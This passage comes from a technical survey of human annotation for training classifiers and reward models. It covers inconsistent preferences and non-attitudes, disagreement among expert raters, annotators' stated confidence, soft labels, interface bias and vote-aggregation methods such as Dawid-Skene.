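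Individual annotators were also inconsistent. When the researchers converted an annotator's ratings of two answers into a choice between them, it matched the choice she had made directly only 60% of the time. Most mismatches involved a tie in one of the tasks, but in 12% of cases she chose one answer directly and rated the other higher.

Dsouza and Kovatchev infer that difficulty depends more on task design than on the items. That may be right, but no annotator did the same task twice, so we don't know whether some would have changed their answers even if the format had stayed the same.

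### Answers with no preference behind them

People often change their answers, and Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should take this more seriously. Developers debate how to combine preferences, but some of the answers they combine may not express a preference. The researchers draw on decades of work on surveys and decision-making to describe three ways attempts to measure preferences can fail.

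A non-attitude is an answer that someone gives without having an opinion, because the task requires one. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. To detect non-attitudes, a developer can show annotators an item again after they have had time to forget it. With two options, someone who answers at random will match their earlier answer about half the time.

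People who care about a matter but have no settled view can also form a preference on the spot, based on what happens to come to mind. For example, patients may react differently to "90% survival rate" and "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same. Presenting the same content in different words tests for this. An annotator who chooses A under 75% of the wordings has a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably train on that preference, but they would not train on a non-attitude, because there is nothing to learn from it.

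Finally, annotators may understand the question differently. One person might take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. In the bakery example, the first person might choose the blunt answer and the second the encouraging one, even if both would give a friend the same advice. Repeating or rewording items doesn't reveal this, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. Developers can instead interview annotators about what the word means to them. They can also test for differential item functioning, which means checking whether groups who answer alike on most items differ sharply on a particular one.

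Repeating items adds little to the cost of annotation. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that a project with 10,000 annotations at $0.50 each could repeat 5% of them for another $250. Each annotator would need at least 15 to 20 repeats for a reliable result. Few existing datasets include deliberate repeats, so they had to look for accidental repeats and near-repeats in two datasets.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

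In PRISM, people chatted with various models and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases where one person had scored the same answer, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. They found 44, with an average gap of 35 points. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model.

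The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes, including the greeting, and 14 (32%) as preferences formed on the spot, including the answer about West, which could seem balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes in doing the task. In one, a person gave 47 to an answer that only repeated the prompt, but gave the same answer 1 elsewhere. The researchers described the remaining case as a real but unsettled view.

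The 57% is a share of inconsistent ratings only, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. It also depends on the researchers' judgement, because they called an inconsistent rating a non-attitude largely if they could not imagine anyone having a preference about the content. Given that criterion, it is unsurprising that they put all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk in that class.

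The paper's figures for how often annotators are inconsistent vary widely. The main text reports large inconsistencies for more than 5% of annotators in both datasets, while in a robustness check 54.9% of similar PRISM pairs are inconsistent. The larger figure may include different answers to similar prompts, which annotators should score differently. The 44 cases are much better evidence that the problem exists, but they don't show how common it is.

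PluriHarms contains prompts that 100 annotators scored from 0 to 100 for harm. It has no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's scores on seven pairs of similar prompts. For the three pairs they judged equivalent, an annotator's two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. For the other four pairs, the researchers expected one prompt to score higher, for example because it asked for more graphic cruelty. In 7.9% of these cases, the annotator scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

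Wording seems to have mattered for the reactor prompts, since the average score dropped from 79.6 to 64.7. For two equivalent questions about security research, 22.2% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), so the wording evidently didn't push them all in one direction. Some may have reacted to particular words, and others may have scored carelessly or moved a slider by accident. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that inattention explains much, because PluriHarms had excluded people who failed attention checks. But someone can pass those checks and still make occasional mistakes. A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent and which should score higher.

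### Does filtering remove noise or people?

If inconsistent answers contain little information, a developer might simply remove the annotators who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested what this would do to PluriHarms. They had three language models sort the prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and used only the themes on which all three agreed. For each annotator and each theme with at least five of her ratings, they calculated:

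inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings

The ratio compares how much an annotator's ratings vary within a theme with how much they vary in random sets of the same number of her ratings. A ratio near 1 means that her ratings vary as much within the theme as in the random sets, and a low ratio means that she rates prompts on the same theme similarly.

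Annotators with a ratio below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than those above it. The researchers then simulated panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and labelling the prompt harmful if most scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

According to an appendix, panels drawn only from the more consistent half of annotators reversed the verdict of panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels drawn only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or all 28 reversals out of about 150. If the total was about 150, excluding the less consistent half changed only about 11% of the verdicts. Either way, the choice of annotators affects close cases.

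It is less clear that the ratio identifies poor annotators. Imagine two people who each rate five prompts about privacy, and whose random sets both have an average variance of 1,000:

| Ratings of five privacy prompts | Variance | Inconsistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 85, 90, 90, 90, 95 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 10, 30, 50, 70, 90 | 800 | 0.8 |

The second person may be answering at random. She may also have read carefully, noticed that some prompts are harmless and others dangerous, and might give exactly the same ratings next week. PluriHarms contains such differences. Annotators gave an average of 28 to a question about how a school records grades and 51 to one about its pupils' personal details, and Ghafouri and colleagues agree that the question about personal details is more harmful. The ratio would make an annotator who drew this distinction look less consistent than one who considers everything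 about privacy dangerous.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't think the filter removes a few bad annotators, because the ratios vary gradually, with no separate group of unreliable people. It doesn't remove an obvious demographic group either, since age, income, politics and other traits explained almost none of the differences. They regard the more permissive ratings as less stable, and warn that treating all annotators alike gives those ratings equal weight. But they acknowledge that excluding annotators can discard valid information along with noise, and suggest giving inconsistent annotators less weight instead. They don't determine whether either approach produces a better reward model.

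A filter can preserve the mix of ages and incomes and still remove a point of view, and this one removed many of the people who considered the prompts less harmful. If those people would give the same ratings again, the developer has discarded a consistent opinion. Checking this would require repeated items, which PluriHarms doesn't have.

### When experts disagree

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) examines whether hiring experts, who presumably have settled views on their own subject, avoids these problems. Three certified psychiatrists rated 360 answers that GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 gave to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes discussing the rating scales and practising together, then rated each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm.

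The three annotators agreed poorly on all eight factors. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. Disagreement was greatest on answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, where ratings were about 0.6 points from the three annotators' average. It was smallest on answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), at 0.46 points. The difference is modest, but a developer would not want more disagreement about answers with such serious risks.

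In interviews afterwards, each psychiatrist described a different clinical framework. Expert A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly lenient if it could not. Expert B cared most about whether the person would seek help, so marked down answers that were safe but cold. Expert C stressed that advice that suits one culture may be wrong for another, and gave the lowest ratings overall.

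The effect was strongest on a factor called "boundaries and ethical disclaimers", which covers how clearly an answer states the chatbot's limits. Expert C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that expert A rated 4. C gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if it suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy. Krippendorff's alpha for this factor was −0.203, worse than chance. This mostly reflects C's stricter standard, which led C to give nearly all the answers the same score, and doesn't mean that A and C ranked them in opposite orders.

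Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would resolve such disagreements. Expert B remarked, "There's no blood test for a good response." The psychiatrists had already practised together, and longer discussions might only make them conform. Settling on one score would also require some of them to give up a defensible clinical view.

The psychiatrists might still have agreed under a clearer policy, even though this argument is convincing that nobody can discover the correct score by discussion. If the instructions had reserved scores above 2 for answers with an explicit reminder, A could have followed that rule without sharing C's views, and most of the disagreement on boundaries would probably have disappeared. The developer would then have decided the clinical question by writing the rule. Other differences, such as how much a cold tone matters to someone in crisis,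 are much harder to put into a rule.

The study used only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't separate the effect of a psychiatrist's framework from that of personal habits. Each psychiatrist rated every answer only once, so nobody knows how consistently they would rate the same answer. They explained their ratings afterwards, so the explanations may be partly hindsight, although C's explanation fits the scores closely.

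### Which remedies fit which causes

Having more annotators label each item helps if mistakes are isolated and most annotators get the item right. A clearer policy helps if annotators would follow the same rule once they knew it, but some disagreements meet neither condition.

| Cause | What it looks like in the data | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A slip by the annotator | An odd vote that she doesn't repeat when she sees the item again | More votes, since others will usually outvote it |
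| An error in the answer that some annotators miss | Annotators who noticed the error vote against those who didn't | More votes if most people can spot it, otherwise a policy that requires checking |
| An unclear request | Votes split according to how annotators read the prompt | A clearer policy on ambiguous requests |
| Different readings of a word such as "helpful" | Each annotator is consistent, but they differ from each other on many items | A clearer policy |
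| Different tastes in length or style | Each annotator leans the same way whenever two answers differ in style | Neither removes the difference, but more votes show how common each taste is |
| Different values or professional frameworks | Each annotator is consistent and can give coherent reasons | Neither shows who is right, though a policy can choose one view |
| A preference formed on the spot | The same annotator changes her answer when the wording or task format changes | A clearer policy on what to weigh, in some cases |
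| A non-attitude | The same annotator gives different answers to an identical item | Neither; the developer can offer a "no preference" option or drop the item |

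## What annotators' confidence adds

An annotator who votes for the encouraging answer about the bakery may be certain or may have nearly picked the other one, and her vote looks the same either way. To tell the difference, a developer has to ask her how sure she is and then decide how far to trust what she says.

### Confidence, accuracy and agreement

Confidence is how sure an annotator says she is, and accuracy is how often she is right when she is that sure. An annotator who is right on nine out of ten items when she says "90%" is well calibrated. Checking this requires items with a known answer, so calibration has no clear meaning under a policy that asks annotators for their own views. Agreement measures how much a group of annotators give the same answer.

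Neither agreement nor confidence among annotators guarantees the other. The table shows five annotators who choose between A and B and say how sure they are.

| Item | What the annotators say | Share of votes for A | Average probability for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | All five are 100% sure of A | 1 | 1 |
| Blurry image | All five are 51% sure of A | 1 | 0.51 |
| Bakery, decided annotators | Three are 100% sure of A, two are 100% sure of B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
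| Bakery, hesitant annotators | Three are 60% sure of A, two are 60% sure of B | 0.6 | 0.52 |

Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, use a case like the blurry image to argue that votes can mislead. All five annotators are close to guessing but vote unanimously. The decided annotators are all certain but still split 3 to 2. Asking about their confidence doesn't change the soft label, but it shows that they weren't hesitating, so more time to consider the two answers probably wouldn't make them agree. A developer who keeps only the average loses this information.

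Votes and confidence are often correlated in practice. Penquitt and colleagues asked three experts to estimate the probability that an object in their relabelled images belonged to a given class. Where the experts' average estimate was at least 0.75, the crowd's average vote share for that class was 0.74 to 0.84, depending on the dataset. Where the estimate was below 0.25, the vote share was 0.17 to 0.29.

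### Ways to ask

The simplest method is to have annotators rate their confidence beside each label. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Waste a Single Annotation*, used two collections of COVID-19 texts with such ratings. VaxxHesitancy contains 3,221 tweets labelled as for vaccination, against it, hesitant or irrelevant, with confidence rated from 1 to 5. CDS contains 1,480 debunked false claims in ten topics. To turn the VaxxHesitancy ratings into probabilities, Wu and colleagues converted a 5 into 1, a 4 into 0.9, and so on down to 0.6 for a 1. They chose this conversion from several because it gave the best classifier, so it doesn't show that annotators who chose 4 were right 90% of the time.

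Collins and colleagues asked 248 people directly for probabilities when labelling 1,000 CIFAR10 images, most of which earlier annotators had disagreed on. Each participant named the most probable class and its probability, could do the same for a second class, and ticked any classes that the image definitely did not show. If someone answered "truck, 70%" and "automobile, 20%" and ruled out six of the other eight classes, the researchers gave 5% to each of the two remaining classes. They also asked participants to consider how 100 other crowdworkers might respond. This can make answers more representative, but it mixes the annotator's own doubt with her forecast of the group's agreement.

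Asking annotators for probabilities takes fewer people but more time than collecting single choices. A participant took a median of 32 seconds per image, compared with about 1.8 seconds for a single choice in CIFAR-10H, the soft-label set that Peterson and colleagues built from 51 votes per image. Six people at 32 seconds each take 192 seconds per image, while 51 people at 1.8 seconds take about 92. The method therefore makes most sense where annotators are scarce, as in medicine.

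Developers often have annotators compare chatbot answers on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". This scale measures the size of the difference, not the annotator's confidence. An annotator can be certain that A is slightly better than B if the only difference is that A corrects a date. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a related approach that also grades the answers in a preference pair as good, normal or bad. Unlike a comparison alone, these grades show whether the preferred answer is any good, but they don't record doubt either. Training with them raised average scores on three reward-model benchmarks by 0.3 to 1.0 points.

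Annotators can also say that they cannot tell. Penquitt and colleagues gave unsure annotators a "can't solve" button and collected more votes on ambiguous objects. One box in a COCO image had shares of 0.73 for "can't solve", 0.19 for "cup" and 0.07 for "bottle". But annotators also used the button for objects that fitted none of the available classes, so a high "can't solve" share can mean either that the object was hard to recognise or that the list had no class for it.

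### Re-weighting confidence by past agreement

One annotator's "90%" may be more reliable than another's. Wu and colleagues had no correct answers to check this against, so they used how much each annotator had agreed with the other annotators. For example, Ana and Bea might label a tweet whose author wants to wait before getting vaccinated. Ana chooses "hesitant" and Bea chooses "against". Each rates her confidence 4 out of 5, which is converted to 0.9, and each names the other's label as her second choice.

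The first step takes into account how many classes there are. With C classes and stated confidence c, the adjusted confidence is:

p = c / (c + (1 − c) × (C − 1))

With four classes, 0.9 becomes 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 3) = 0.75 for both women.

The second step uses two rates from the items that an annotator shares with others. The hit rate h is how often she gives a label when at least one colleague gives it too. The solo rate f is how often she gives it when no colleague does. The new confidence is:

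p_new = h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

| | Ana, "hesitant" | Bea, "against" |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| After the first step | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Hit rate for this label | 40 of 50 tweets = 0.8 | 40 of 50 tweets = 0.8 |
| Solo rate for this label | 10 of 100 tweets = 0.1 | 40 of 100 tweets = 0.4 |
| After the second step | 0.96 | 0.86 |

Each woman's remaining probability goes to her second choice, and the final soft label is the average of the two distributions. "Hesitant" gets (0.96 + 0.14) / 2 = 0.55 and "against" gets 0.45. The stated confidences would have produced a tie.

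Bea loses influence because she often says "against" when nobody else does. She may be careless, or she may have a considered view that refusing a vaccine for now amounts to opposing it. Labels based on that view raise her solo rate just as careless ones would, so the method penalises a confident minority even where the minority is right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that agreement is a poor guide to reliability if bad annotators agree with each other. They also assume that every text has one true label. If the policy asks for annotators' own views, the re-weighting treats an unusual opinion as a sign of unreliability.

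The published formulas also have a loophole. If an annotator states full confidence (c = 1), the first step gives 1, and the second step leaves it at 1 whatever her solo rate, as long as her hit rate is above zero. Bea could have kept her full weight by choosing 5 instead of 4, and someone who wanted to slant the labels could do the same.

Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on several versions of the labels. They report F1 scores and calibration error, which is the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy.

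| Training labels | VaxxHesitancy: F1 | VaxxHesitancy: calibration error | CDS: F1 | CDS: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, confidence ignored | 70.2 | 0.237 | 67.1 | 0.211 |
| Hard label, votes weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 0.198 | 69.0 | 0.190 |
| Soft label from stated confidence | 74.5 | 0.106 | 71.1 | 0.096 |
| Soft label after re-weighting | 75.2 | 0.099 | 70.4 | 0.118 |

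Annotators' stated confidence helped on both datasets, and about half of the improvement in F1 came from using it to choose a better hard label. Soft labels roughly halved the remaining calibration error. Re-weighting gained 0.7 points on one dataset and lost 0.7 on CDS, which the researchers think had too many classes and too few shared items to estimate each annotator's record. Scores varied a lot between test runs, so neither difference means much. The test items were mostly ones on which annotators had agreed with high confidence, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifiers handle contested texts.

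### What a soft label does in training

The cross-entropy penalty from the blurry cat example also applies to the bakery pair. With a soft label of 0.6 for A and a prediction q for A, the penalty is −0.6 × log q − 0.4 × log(1 − q). Its slope, −0.6 / q + 0.4 / (1 − q), is zero when 0.6 × (1 − q) = 0.4 × q, so the penalty is lowest at q = 0.6. With the hard label A, the penalty is −log q, which falls as q rises, so training pushes the prediction towards 1.

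| Prediction for A | Penalty with the soft label 0.6 | Penalty with the hard label A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.673 | 0.511 |
| 0.8 | 0.778 | 0.223 |
| 0.9 | 0.984 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.848 | 0.010 |

A classifier that gives A a 99% probability receives almost the lowest possible penalty under the hard label, but the highest penalty in the table under the soft label.

A developer can get the same effect as soft labels by using single votes. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) drew one vote per image at random in each round of training and used it as a hard label. For the bakery pair, the label would be A in about 60% of rounds and B in the rest, so the average penalty would equal the soft-label penalty. On CIFAR-10H, both methods had a calibration error of about 0.019 and accuracy of about 87%, compared with 0.070 and 85.7% for majority labels.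 With only 5 to 50 votes per image, single votes did slightly better than soft labels, but the researchers ran each comparison only five times, and no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that where annotators systematically disagree, the distribution of votes is the correct target and a single label is a poor approximation of it. This is convincing if the model is meant to predict how people will answer. But if the item has one true answer that some annotators missed, as Wu and colleagues assume, the votes are only evidence about the target, and a model that reproduces them exactly also reproduces the mistakes.

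### Do models trained on soft labels do better?

In 2019, Peterson and colleagues found that training on CIFAR-10H made image classifiers better calibrated and more robust to images altered to fool them. In 2022, Collins and colleagues compared those labels with their own. They trained on 7,000 images, of which only 900 had soft labels, and tested on 3,000 others. The altered images come from a standard attack that changes pixels slightly in whichever direction most increases the penalty. Lower is better in every column.

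| Labels for the 900 images | Penalty on human soft labels | Calibration error | Penalty on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 2.03 | 0.277 | 15.5 |
| Equal probability for every class | 1.60 | 0.203 | 10.2 |
| CIFAR-10H, about 51 people per image | 1.33 | 0.201 | 8.8 |
| Stated probabilities, about 6 people per image | 1.37 | 0.203 | 8.9 |

Six people who stated probabilities were about as useful as 51 who voted. But labels that gave every class equal probability, and so contained no information about the image, improved calibration just as much. Much of the benefit therefore came from making the classifier less certain in general. The exact probabilities also added little. When Collins and colleagues kept only the two classes an annotator had named and gave each 50%, the penalty on human soft labels was 1.300, against 1.287 with the stated probabilities. That difference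 is well within the margin of error, although they conclude that the probabilities help. Naming a second class would have taken an estimated 77 seconds per image across six people, half as long as adding probabilities.

Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested this alternative explanation with label smoothing, which needs no extra annotators. For every item, label smoothing takes the same fixed amount of probability from the majority label and spreads it equally across all classes. The data came from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

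| Result on ChaosNLI | Hard labels | Label smoothing, five strengths | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority label | 76.9% | 76.2–77.5% | 77.8% |
| Distance from the human votes (lower is better) | 0.226 | 0.175–0.201 | 0.136 |
| Correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement | 0.49 | 0.45–0.49 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error against the majority label | 0.036 | 0.047–0.201 | 0.098 |

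The gain in accuracy was not statistically significant. Smoothing brought the model about halfway to the soft-label result on distance but did not help it identify contested items. Identifying them required many votes on each item. Ten votes per item gave most of the improvement in distance, but the correlation kept rising until there were 20 to 50.

Soft labels increased calibration error here, partly because of how that error is measured. If 62% of people say that a sentence follows, a model that predicts 0.62 matches them exactly. But calibration is measured against the majority label, and on such items the model is always right with only 62% confidence, so it counts as underconfident.

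Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, are less convinced that soft-label training is necessary. In their main dataset, five annotators graded the severity of bullying in each Instagram comment, and all five chose the same grade for only 4.1% of comments. The researchers trained a model on majority labels, then adjusted its probabilities. On three datasets, this achieved most of the improvement in how well the probabilities matched the annotators' votes, and training on the vote distributions added only a little.

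Kohli also tried an adjustment after training, and it closed only about a sixth of the gap in distance. The two results may be compatible. Kohli tuned the hard-label model's adjustment to fit majority labels, which did little to lower the model's certainty. Bisharat and colleagues had only five votes per comment, far fewer than Kohli found necessary for learning which items are contested, so they had less to gain from retraining.

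Other recent tests are mixed:

- In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), hard labels gave the highest F1 when all annotators were included. Soft labels weighted by the intensity of the emotion narrowed the gap and matched the annotators' uncertainty better.
- *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) deals with arguments that leave a part unstated. With soft labels, a model found 70.6% of the implicit cases, on which annotators disagreed most, compared with 60.8% with hard labels. The training objective changed along with the labels, and the researchers say they cannot isolate the cause.
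- In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), soft labels improved the accuracy of three small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by 0.9 to 4.9 points over new majority labels.
- Penquitt and colleagues saw only slight improvements in calibration when they trained object detectors on soft labels, and blame training penalties designed for hard ones.

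For a developer who only needs the most likely class, soft labels don't reliably improve accuracy. They are more useful for a model that has to flag contested cases, such as one that sends doubtful posts to a human moderator.

### When the interface suggests an answer

Vote shares can overstate agreement if annotators don't form their opinions independently. In Penquitt and colleagues' study, annotators who were unsure, tired or answering by habit may have accepted the class the interface suggested. To measure this effect, the researchers had 11 annotators label 1,000 objects from each dataset (or from each group of related classes in COCO) without a suggestion. The table gives the average share of votes for the class suggested in the main task.

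| Objects | Without a suggestion | With a suggestion | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, kitchen | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.806 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.845 | 0.915 | 0.877 |
| Cityscapes | 0.827 | 0.888 | 0.882 |
| COCO, animals | 0.784 | 0.829 | 0.819 |
| COCO, people | 0.883 | 0.876 | 0.877 |
| KITTI | 0.886 | 0.868 | 0.871 |

The suggestion added almost 17 percentage points for kitchen objects, where a cup can easily be mistaken for a bowl. It had no such effect on KITTI or on people in COCO. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the suggestion's effect, because the researchers also shuffled the classes in the second task to stop annotators from settling into a rhythm. Annotating without suggestions took about twice as long, so the researchers didn't do it for every object.

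They corrected the remaining labels with a formula tuned separately for each set of objects. For kitchen objects, it multiplies the suggested class's share by 0.3 and rescales all the shares to add up to 1. If "cup" was suggested and the votes were 0.9 for "cup" and 0.1 for "bowl", the new share for "cup" is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.1) = 0.73.

The correction removed 57% of the average bias for kitchen objects and 55% for Pascal VOC, but only 21% for animals and 9% for Cityscapes. These figures include the objects used to tune the formula, so they may be slightly too high. Individual labels improved much less than the averages. For kitchen objects, the distance between the labels with and without a suggestion shrank by only 9%. The formula also can't change a unanimous vote, since 0.3 / 0.3 is still 1. If all 11 annotators called a bowl a cup because of the suggestion, the corrected label is still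 100% "cup".

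## How votes are combined and what the model learns

After annotators vote on an item, a developer has to turn their votes into training labels. The simplest method is to keep the answer with the most votes. A developer can also train on every vote as a separate example, or give more weight to annotators who seem more accurate.

### Majority vote

A majority vote is good at removing random mistakes. If five annotators choose between two answers and each independently makes a mistake on 10% of items, the majority is wrong on fewer than 1% of items. Voting helps less when annotators are less accurate. If each is right 60% of the time, the majority of five is correct on 68% of items, and it takes 51 annotators to reach about 93%.

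Majority voting also gives a careful annotator the same weight as a careless one. Suppose Dana is right on 90% of items, and Eli and Finn are each right on 60%. If their errors are independent, the majority of the three is right on 79% of items, so the developer would get more accurate labels from Dana alone.

### Weighting votes by accuracy

Now suppose Dana says A while Eli and Finn say B. If A is the right answer, Dana is right and the other two are wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is right, the probability of these votes is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. If A and B were equally likely before anyone voted, then:

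P(A is right) = 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

So the majority answer, B, is probably wrong. The same calculation gives each vote a weight of ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy)), which is 2.20 for Dana and 0.41 each for Eli and Finn. Outvoting Dana would take six annotators as accurate as Eli. An annotator who is right half the time has a weight of 0, and one who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so that annotator's vote for A counts as evidence for B.

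Developers rarely know these accuracies. They can estimate them with gold items, but Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do so without knowing any of the right answers. They were concerned with errors in patients' records. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Make a first estimate of the right answer to every item, usually by majority vote.
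2. Treat these estimates as correct and calculate each annotator's error rates. For every right answer c and every label l, divide the number of c items that she labelled l by the number of c items that she labelled at all. Also calculate how common each answer is.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability of each answer for every item, as in the calculation for Dana, Eli and Finn.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

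With p_c for how common answer c is, and rate_a(c, l) for how often annotator a gives label l when c is right, step 3 is:

P(c is right) = p_c × rate_1(c, l_1) × rate_2(c, l_2) × … / (the same product, summed over all possible answers)

After the first round, step 2 counts an item with a 0.7 probability of being "cat" as 0.7 of a cat and 0.3 of something else. The algorithm keeps a full table of error rates for each annotator, so it can learn that someone often labels dogs as cats but rarely labels cats as dogs. *Convergence Behavior of an Adversarial Weak Supervision Method* (2024) describes a simpler version that gives each annotator a single accuracy.

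As an example of the simpler version, suppose Dana, Eli and Finn label 100 items and their votes split exactly as their accuracies predict. They all agree on 34 items. Dana is outvoted on 18, Eli on 24 and Finn on 24. The algorithm's only input is these votes, and A and B are equally common.

| Round | Dana's estimated accuracy | Eli's and Finn's estimated accuracy | Probability that Dana is right when she is alone |
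|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| After many more | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The algorithm starts with the majority's label and switches to Dana's only in the sixth round. Dawid and Skene called the method "slow but sure".

Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018), in *Fast Dawid-Skene*, sped up the Dawid-Skene algorithm by keeping only the most likely answer for each item after every round. They report that this was up to 7.84 times faster on standard datasets, with similar accuracy. In the example above, however, the fast version would stop after one round with the majority's answers, because 0.31 is below one half. The original algorithm eventually identifies Dana as the better annotator by using the small probabilities that the fast version discards.

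### One right answer and independent errors

All this assumes that every item has one right answer and that annotators err independently. Sinha and colleagues justify assuming independence by saying that crowdworkers generally don't know each other or see each other's votes, but people who have never met can still misread the same ambiguous rule or accept the same suggestion from the interface. If five annotators with an accuracy of 60% all say B, and their errors are independent, the probability that B is right is 0.88. If they always make the same mistakes, the probability is only 0.6, because five votes then contain no more information than one.

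The algorithm also can't determine whether most annotators are right or most are wrong. The votes in the table would fit equally well if Dana were right on 10% of items and the other two on 40%. The algorithm avoids this solution only because it starts from the majority vote. More generally, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *Spectral Methods meet EM* that its answer can depend on where it starts. They get a better starting point by dividing the annotators into three groups and comparing the groups' labels. Their proof that this works still requires each group, on average, to choose the right label more often than any particular wrong one. It also assumes that an annotator's error rates are the same for every item of a class, so a blurry photo of a cat is no harder to label than a sharp one.

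The method is still used, now with language models as annotators. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used it to combine labels from two models. With only two annotators, every disagreement is one against one, so the votes alone can't show which model is more accurate. The researchers therefore used 400 human labels to set the initial error rates. They assumed that the two models err independently, which is doubtful if the models learned from similar text.

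For chatbot preferences, the assumption of one right answer is the bigger problem. Suppose a dataset contains many pairs like the bakery one, and the same three annotators always choose encouragement while the same two always choose frankness. The algorithm would rate the three as always right and the two as always wrong, and would then give the encouraging answer a probability close to 1. A developer who read this number as certainty would not know that two of the five annotators disagreed.

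### What a reward model learns from a 3 to 2 vote

Training on every vote avoids declaring a winner. The bakery pair appears five times in the training data, three times with A as the chosen answer and twice with B. As with the soft label, the penalty is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.6. For a Bradley-Terry model, the best gap between the two scores is therefore ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41, and a larger gap increases the penalty. If each vote is a separate example, the only difference from soft-label training is that a pair with five votes counts for more than a pair with three. *Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) calls soft labels made from vote shares "naive soft" because they give every annotator equal weight.

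With the majority label, the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows, from 0.313 at a gap of 1 to 0.127 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. There is therefore no best gap, and training pushes the gap for the bakery pair upwards without limit, just as it does for the unanimous pair about Australia's capital.

Real reward models don't reach either result exactly. To do so, a model would need a separate, freely adjustable score for every answer, but real models calculate all scores with the same parameters. Changing those parameters to widen the gap between two answers' scores also changes the gaps between other pairs.

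In an extreme case, a model can't tell the bakery pair from a similar pair on which the vote was 5 to 0, so it has to give both the same gap. The ten votes together split 8 to 2, so the best gap is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39, which is too large for the bakery pair and too small for the other.

Sharing one gap across similar pairs also limits the gaps that majority labels produce. If most annotators prefer the encouraging answer on 60 of 100 pairs that the model treats as alike, the best shared gap is again 0.41. Developers stop training after a limited number of passes through the data, long before any gap grows very large.

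### Random flips shrink gaps, shared biases move them

Random mistakes have a predictable effect if a developer trains on every vote. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer A, and suppose each vote has a probability e of being replaced by its opposite. The recorded share for A consists of A votes that stayed the same and B votes that flipped:

recorded share = p × (1 − e) + (1 − p) × e = p + e × (1 − 2p)

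Subtracting one half from both sides gives a more useful form:

recorded share − 0.5 = (1 − 2e) × (p − 0.5)

Every preference moves towards an even split by the same factor. With e = 0.1, the distance from 0.5 shrinks by a fifth.

| Share who prefer A | Recorded share with 10% flips | Best gap without flips | Best gap with 10% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
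| 0.9 | 0.82 | 2.20 | 1.52 |
| 1 | 0.90 | no limit | 2.20 |

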